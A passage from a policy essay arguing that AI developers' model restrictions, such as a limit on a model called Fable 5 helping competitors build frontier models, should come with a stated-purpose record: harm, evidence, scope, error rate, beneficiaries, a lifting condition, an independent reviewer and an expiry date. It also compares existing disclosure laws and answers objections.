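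| | Must the developer give a reason for each restriction? | Can an outsider contest the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and change logs | No, though some do | No formal route |
| Anthropic's risk reports | No | No formal route |
| SB 53 | No, only a list of general restrictions | No right to sue over one |
| EU AI Act | No | Business users of a model can complain about breaches of the act |
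| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their terms | No, unless they accept complaints |

None of them reliably does both. Under SB 53, a large developer has to justify a material change to its general safety framework, but it may not have to justify adding a filter to a single model.

### A model record, filled in for Fable 5

A useful stated-purpose record would fit on a page or two. Besides the harm and the evidence, it would list exactly what the developer restricts, how often the restriction affects people it isn't aimed at, and who benefits from it. It would also include a condition for lifting the restriction, a reviewer other than the restriction's author, and an expiry date. Anthropic has published enough to fill in about half of such a record for Fable 5's limit on frontier model development.

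| Entry | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Claude could speed up developers whose safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's | Recorded |
| Evidence | A general argument in the February risk report, which is unsure whether faster development raises risk overall; no measurement of how much Fable 5 helps a rival | Partial |
| Scope | Three examples: pretraining pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure and chip design | Partial |
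| Error rate | A statement that the classifier is among those that make the fewest mistakes, without a figure | **Gap** |
| Who gains | A reference to the ban on building competing models, and the phrase "competitive use safeguards" | Partial |
| Condition for lifting | None | **Gap** |
| Reviewer | None named for this limit | **Gap** |
| Expiry | None | **Gap** |

The error rate needs two numbers, the share of harmless requests that are flagged and the share of flagged requests that are harmless. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are frontier development work by competitors. The classifier catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 of the rest, or about 2,000 requests. Anthropic could truthfully say that it leaves 99.98 per cent of harmless requests alone, yet 69 per cent of the requests it flagged would be harmless. It would have flagged 0.029 per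 cent of all traffic, close to the 0.03 per cent that Anthropic first estimated for the limit. That estimate therefore did not show how often the limit would affect the wrong people.

The most serious gap is the lack of a stated condition for lifting the limit. Anthropic could promise to lift it once people can download a model that is just as good at building training systems, because refusing to help would then protect nobody. That promise would work against Anthropic's interests if its real aim were to hold back competitors.

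Each new model release would be a natural expiry date for the limit. Anthropic would then have to justify the limit again for the new model or drop it. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to defend the limit in the new system card to keep it in Fable 5.1.

### Objections

People can write whatever reasons they like. The French finance minister told his prefects which reason to give, and Ross's department looked for another agency to supply one. A written record will not stop a company from doing the same, and a polished one could make a bad restriction look respectable.

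But a court discredited both of those reasons by comparing them with the government's internal papers. A reviewer of an AI restriction would need similar access, including to staff e-mails about whom the restriction would affect. The record should also include a published error rate and a condition for lifting the restriction. These are harder to tailor to a desired conclusion than reasons are, because somebody can later check them against events.

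Disclosure could also help attackers. If Anthropic published the exact boundary of its biology filter, people could design requests that stayed just outside it. This justifies hiding some details, but hardly the whole record. Knowing that a filter expires in December, or that a third of its flags are mistakes, doesn't help anybody build a weapon. SB 53 already allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version, which the reviewer could read, for five years.

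Fixed purposes can also prevent useful changes. A company that builds a filter against biological weapons may discover that the filter also catches people trying to poison their relatives. Stopping the company from using it for that would be foolish. The company should write a new record for the new use, so that the extension is openly authorised. If the danger is urgent, it could act first and publish the record within a few days.

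Expiry dates need more care, because losing some restrictions by accident would be dangerous. For a bioweapons filter, a missed renewal deadline could trigger an outside review while the filter stayed on. The limit on helping competitors build models could lapse if its deadline passed, since Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping it and would be unlikely to forget to renew it.
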